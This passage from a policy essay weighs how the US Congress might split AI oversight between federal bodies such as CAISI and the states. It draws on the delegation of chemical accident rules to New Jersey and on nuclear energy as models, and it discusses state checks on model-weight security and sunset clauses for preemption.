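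States could still do some of the inspection. California officials could use federal standards to check how a developer in San Francisco protects its model weights, while CAISI kept the classified tests. Federal reviewers could judge the state's work every few years, which would partly address Bullock's concern about states' capacity. There is a precedent in New Jersey, where the Environmental Protection Agency has delegated federal chemical accident rules to the state's own programme, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection.

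The chemical model fits the present state laws best, because a federal minimum on disclosure can let states require more. Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress required only a safety framework. The three leading AI bills of December 2026 would likewise leave stronger state laws in place. The model's main disadvantage is that developers would still face different state rules, so Congress might want to pair it with a single reporting form that every state had to accept.

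Congress could also combine these approaches, as it did for nuclear energy. It could let only a federal agency decide whether to release the most dangerous models, and let states enforce stricter rules on disclosure and the security of model weights. Any bar on state rules should end automatically if the federal programme expires. Even then, a state that had gone years without an AI office would need time to hire staff and write rules, whereas New Jersey already had both when the federal chemical programme lapsed.
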